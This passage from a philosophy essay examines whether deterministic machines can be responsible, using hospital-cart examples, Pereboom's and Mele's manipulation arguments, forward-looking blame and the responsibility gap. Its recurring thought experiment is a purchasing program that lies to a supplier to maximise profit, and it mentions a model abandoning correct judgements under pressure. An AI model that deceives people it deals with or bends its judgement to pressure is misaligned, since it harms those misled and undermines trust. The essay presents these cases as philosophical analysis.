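| Walls repainted blue | 2 | 5 | Short | Short |
| Wet floor | 6 | 5 | Long | Short |
| Wet floor, urgent blood | 10 | 15 | Short | Short |
| Patient on a stretcher | 22 | 5 | Long | Short |

On an ordinary day nobody could tell the carts apart. When the reasons change, only the first cart changes its route in a way that makes sense. A third cart that took the long route only when the walls were blue would also fail to respond sensibly to reasons, although its route would vary.

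Fischer and Ravizza require the mechanism to recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, including some moral reasons, and to act on at least some sufficient reason to do otherwise. They don't require it to respond to every good reason, since that would mean nobody could be responsible for weakness of will, as when someone knows she should stop drinking and pours another glass.

Trials alone may not show whether a mechanism passes. A cart that looked up each of the five situations in a table, like the one for tic-tac-toe, would take the same routes as the first cart. Fischer and Ravizza could still deny that looking up a row counts as recognising a reason.

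Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, tried something like this test on a language model. Porter turned off the model's randomness, posed moral dilemmas, and then added considerations such as a personal relationship or social pressure. Porter took adjusted judgements as evidence of responsiveness and said that unchanged judgements would refute the hypothesis. Adjusted judgements are weak evidence, because the changes also have to be suitable. An agent that drops a correct judgement when people press it to is responding to the wrong thing, like the cart that reacts to blue paint.

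Passing the test in the table also doesn't make the first cart a fit target for blame. It avoids the patient because someone entered the number 20, and nothing in its program represents running into people as wronging them. It would treat a spilled bucket the same way if someone had entered 20 for the bucket.

### Professor Plum and Ernie

Somebody chose the cart's numbers. Manipulation arguments try to show that choosing an agent's motives for it takes away its responsibility, and that determinism does the same. In Pereboom's four-case argument, Professor Plum kills Ms White for his own advantage. In every case, he meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set. Nobody forces him, he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him, and his reasoning is often selfish but responds to reasons. Something beyond his control always determines his decision:

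1. Neuroscientists can control Plum's brain from a distance. Just before he starts to deliberate, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish, which ensures that he decides to kill White. Otherwise he wouldn't have done it.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life so that his reasoning would often be selfish, and would lead him to kill White in these circumstances.
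3. Plum's community trained him in childhood to reason selfishly, with the same result.
4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world, and the past and the laws of nature produced the same reasoning and the same decision.

Pereboom expects us to say that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible in the later one. In his view, the best explanation of why Plum isn't responsible in the first case is that factors beyond his control determined his decision, which is equally true in the fourth case. Pereboom concludes that nobody in a deterministic world deserves blame.

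Alfred Mele's zygote argument needs only one strange case. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and can work out everything that will follow from anything she does. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time, so she assembles a zygote atom by atom and places it in a woman called Mary. It grows into Ernie, a thoughtful and self-controlled man. Thirty years later he deliberates, judges a certain action to be best and performs it, and this brings about the event Diana wanted. The argument then goes:

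1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie does not act freely and is not responsible for what he does.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came about and how an ordinary zygote comes about in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe acts freely or is responsible.

Mele doesn't endorse the conclusion, since he is officially undecided about compatibilism.

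A program that negotiates purchases for a company can tell a supplier the truth about a rival offer or lie. It predicts the outcome of each choice and lies because it gives profit a very high weight. It would have told the truth if the fine for lying had been larger. In a version of Pereboom's first case, an engineer raised the weight on profit by remote control a moment before the program deliberated. In the second, the designer wrote the weight into the original code, knowing that it would produce this lie. In the third, the company trained the program by rewarding hard bargains. In the fourth, the weight came from an automatic process whose result nobody intended. The program makes the same comparison in all four cases. If the engineer's interference excuses the program in the first case, then by Pereboom's reasoning the program is also excused in the fourth.

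The second case doesn't happen to people, but programmers write goals into programs every day. Unlike Diana, they don't usually know which particular acts will follow. The designer of our purchasing program may have wanted profit without ever thinking of this supplier.

### Two compatibilist replies

The philosopher Michael McKenna calls a reply "soft-line" if it looks for a relevant difference between manipulated agents and ordinary determined ones. Such replies are easiest to make about Pereboom's first case. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) considers only that case and argues that such interference damages Plum's ability to act intentionally at all, which would make his behavior more like a seizure than a crime.

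Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own suggests another difference. Roughly, people make a mechanism their own by coming to see themselves as the source of what it does and as fair targets for other people's reactions. Plum had no chance to do this with reasoning that someone produced a moment ago by pressing a button. The purchasing program didn't make its new weight its own in any sense either.

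Pereboom has answered such replies by changing his cases so that Plum meets the additional condition. One can also start from the second case, where Plum has had a lifetime to get used to his character. Ernie's case is even harder for the soft line, because he grew up normally, had every chance to reconsider his values, and deliberates as well as anyone. Only Diana's plan distinguishes him from an ordinary person. If lightning had assembled the same zygote, he would have had the same life and the same thoughts, so it is hard to see why her plan should excuse him.

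McKenna prefers a "hard-line" reply, which accepts that manipulated agents who meet all the compatibilist conditions can be free and responsible. He runs Pereboom's argument in reverse, starting with the fourth case. If we don't assume that determinism excuses anyone, it is at least an open question whether Plum is responsible in that case. If there is no relevant difference between the cases, it is an open question in the first case too. Fischer treats Ernie similarly. He begins with an ordinary couple in a deterministic world whose child grows up to perform the same action as Ernie, and argues that Ernie's responsibility does not depend on whether an agent started the chain of events.

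The drawback is that we may have to blame a man for a murder that other people arranged by giving him his motives. This is easier to accept because we can also blame the neuroscientists, and blaming them doesn't mean blaming Plum less. A compatibilist can also excuse Plum in the first case (the soft line) and still hold Ernie responsible (the hard line), which seems the most plausible combination. An engineer who overrides a program's settings just before it acts has interfered with how it deliberates, while a designer who gave it its original settings has only helped to make it what it is.

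Even so, hardly anyone will want to blame the purchasing program, no matter who wrote its goals. That may be because it doesn't understand what is wrong with lying. To test whether the designer matters, we have to imagine a program with as much moral understanding as an adult, one that has lived among people for years and has reconsidered its love of profit but kept it. The designer's contribution then looks much like that of a person's genes and parents. An incompatibilist can accept this comparison and conclude that neither the program nor the person deserves blame.

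### Blame that looks forward

Whether anyone in these cases *deserves* blame is a different question from whether blaming them would do any good. Forward-looking accounts, which Moritz Schlick and J. J. C. Smart defended in the twentieth century, justify blame by its effects, such as changing what the wrongdoer does next. Determinism does not threaten these accounts, which in fact depend on blame having fairly reliable effects.

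A deterministic learner illustrates this. Suppose the first hospital cart starts with a cost of 1 for a wet floor, so the short route costs 3 in the wet. The cart takes it and skids into a trolley. Each time staff press a complaint button, the cost of a wet floor rises by 1. After three presses the short route costs 6 in the wet, and the cart takes the long one. Its starting state and the complaints determine every step. Complaining to the cart with the fixed route would change nothing, which gives us another reason to distinguish the two machines. McCarthy makes a similar point when he suggests that one might praise a robot to get it "to do more of the same". He leaves open whether all praise and blame of robots is artificial.

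Blame can have good effects and still be unfair. Staff could make the cart more careful by pressing the button after a journey on which it hit nothing, and publicly blaming an innocent person might deter others very well. A forward-looking account needs a further rule against this. Desert supplies one, because an innocent person doesn't deserve blame. But a rule against sacrificing innocent people for others' benefit would also work, and one can accept it without thinking that the guilty deserve to suffer.

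Pressing a button also leaves out most of what people do when they blame each other. P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that to hold someone responsible is to be prone to attitudes such as resentment and indignation, which respond to the ill will in people's actions. He thought these attitudes were so central to human life that we can't seriously imagine giving them up, whatever we discover about determinism. Gary Watson built on this by arguing that a responsible agent must be able to take part in a moral conversation. Staff who press the button aren't conversing with the cart, and it has no ill will to resent. A machine that could understand a complaint and dispute or accept it for good reasons would be a better candidate for responsibility. But feeling resentment toward someone doesn't show that they deserve it.

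Pereboom thinks we can give up desert and keep most of what matters. *Precis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* calls his view "optimistic skepticism". On this view, we can still tell people they have acted badly and ask them to explain themselves, to protect those they hurt, help them do better, and repair the relationship. We can detain a dangerous offender on the same grounds as we quarantine someone with an infectious disease, who has done nothing to deserve it. We also owe the offender decent treatment, as we do people in quarantine.

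The same holds for a deterministic program. Designers can let it deliberate, find out which consideration caused its mistake, correct it, or take it out of service, without anyone deciding what it deserves. The clearest loss is retribution, which makes wrongdoers suffer just because they deserve it. SDFW does not support retribution, and neither does reasons-responsiveness without a further argument connecting it to desert.

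### Who answers for a machine

In 2004 Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed treating some artificial agents as moral agents even if they lack free will, mental states and responsibility. They require only that a system interacts with its surroundings and can change its state by itself, adapt, and do good or harm. They separate accountability, which such a system can have, from responsibility, which it need not have. If the system causes harm, we can modify, disconnect or delete it. As List notes, they also say that such agents could have acted differently if they had chosen differently, which is the same conditional analysis that fails in Danielle's case.

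This still leaves the question of who should answer to the people the machine has harmed. Andreas Matthias argued in the same year that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold makers or operators responsible for a machine because they can control and foresee what it does. When a machine changes its own rules through experience, nobody may be able to control or foresee its behaviour, and the machine isn't a fit target for blame. The gap remains even if the machine is deterministic, because the learning cart's programmers could in principle have calculated its route on any given morning, but only if they had known every complaint that staff would make.

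The responsibility gap is widest when the question is who deserves blame. In many legal systems, a manufacturer that took every reasonable care may still have to pay for the harm a defective product does. Lawmakers can assign duties for a learning machine in the same way, deciding before anything goes wrong who must compensate victims and who must repair or withdraw the machine. But if no one could have foreseen an accident, it may be that nobody deserves blame for it, as with many accidents that involve no machine.

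List compares AI systems with corporations, which are also artificial agents. He cites Kendy Hess, who argues that corporations act from their own motives and are morally responsible for what they do. Even on that view, blaming a company doesn't clear the directors who ran it. Likewise, holding a future program responsible for a lie wouldn't clear the designer who wrote its goals expecting it to lie. A designer who couldn't foresee the particular lie may still be to blame for releasing a program she knew might learn to deceive.
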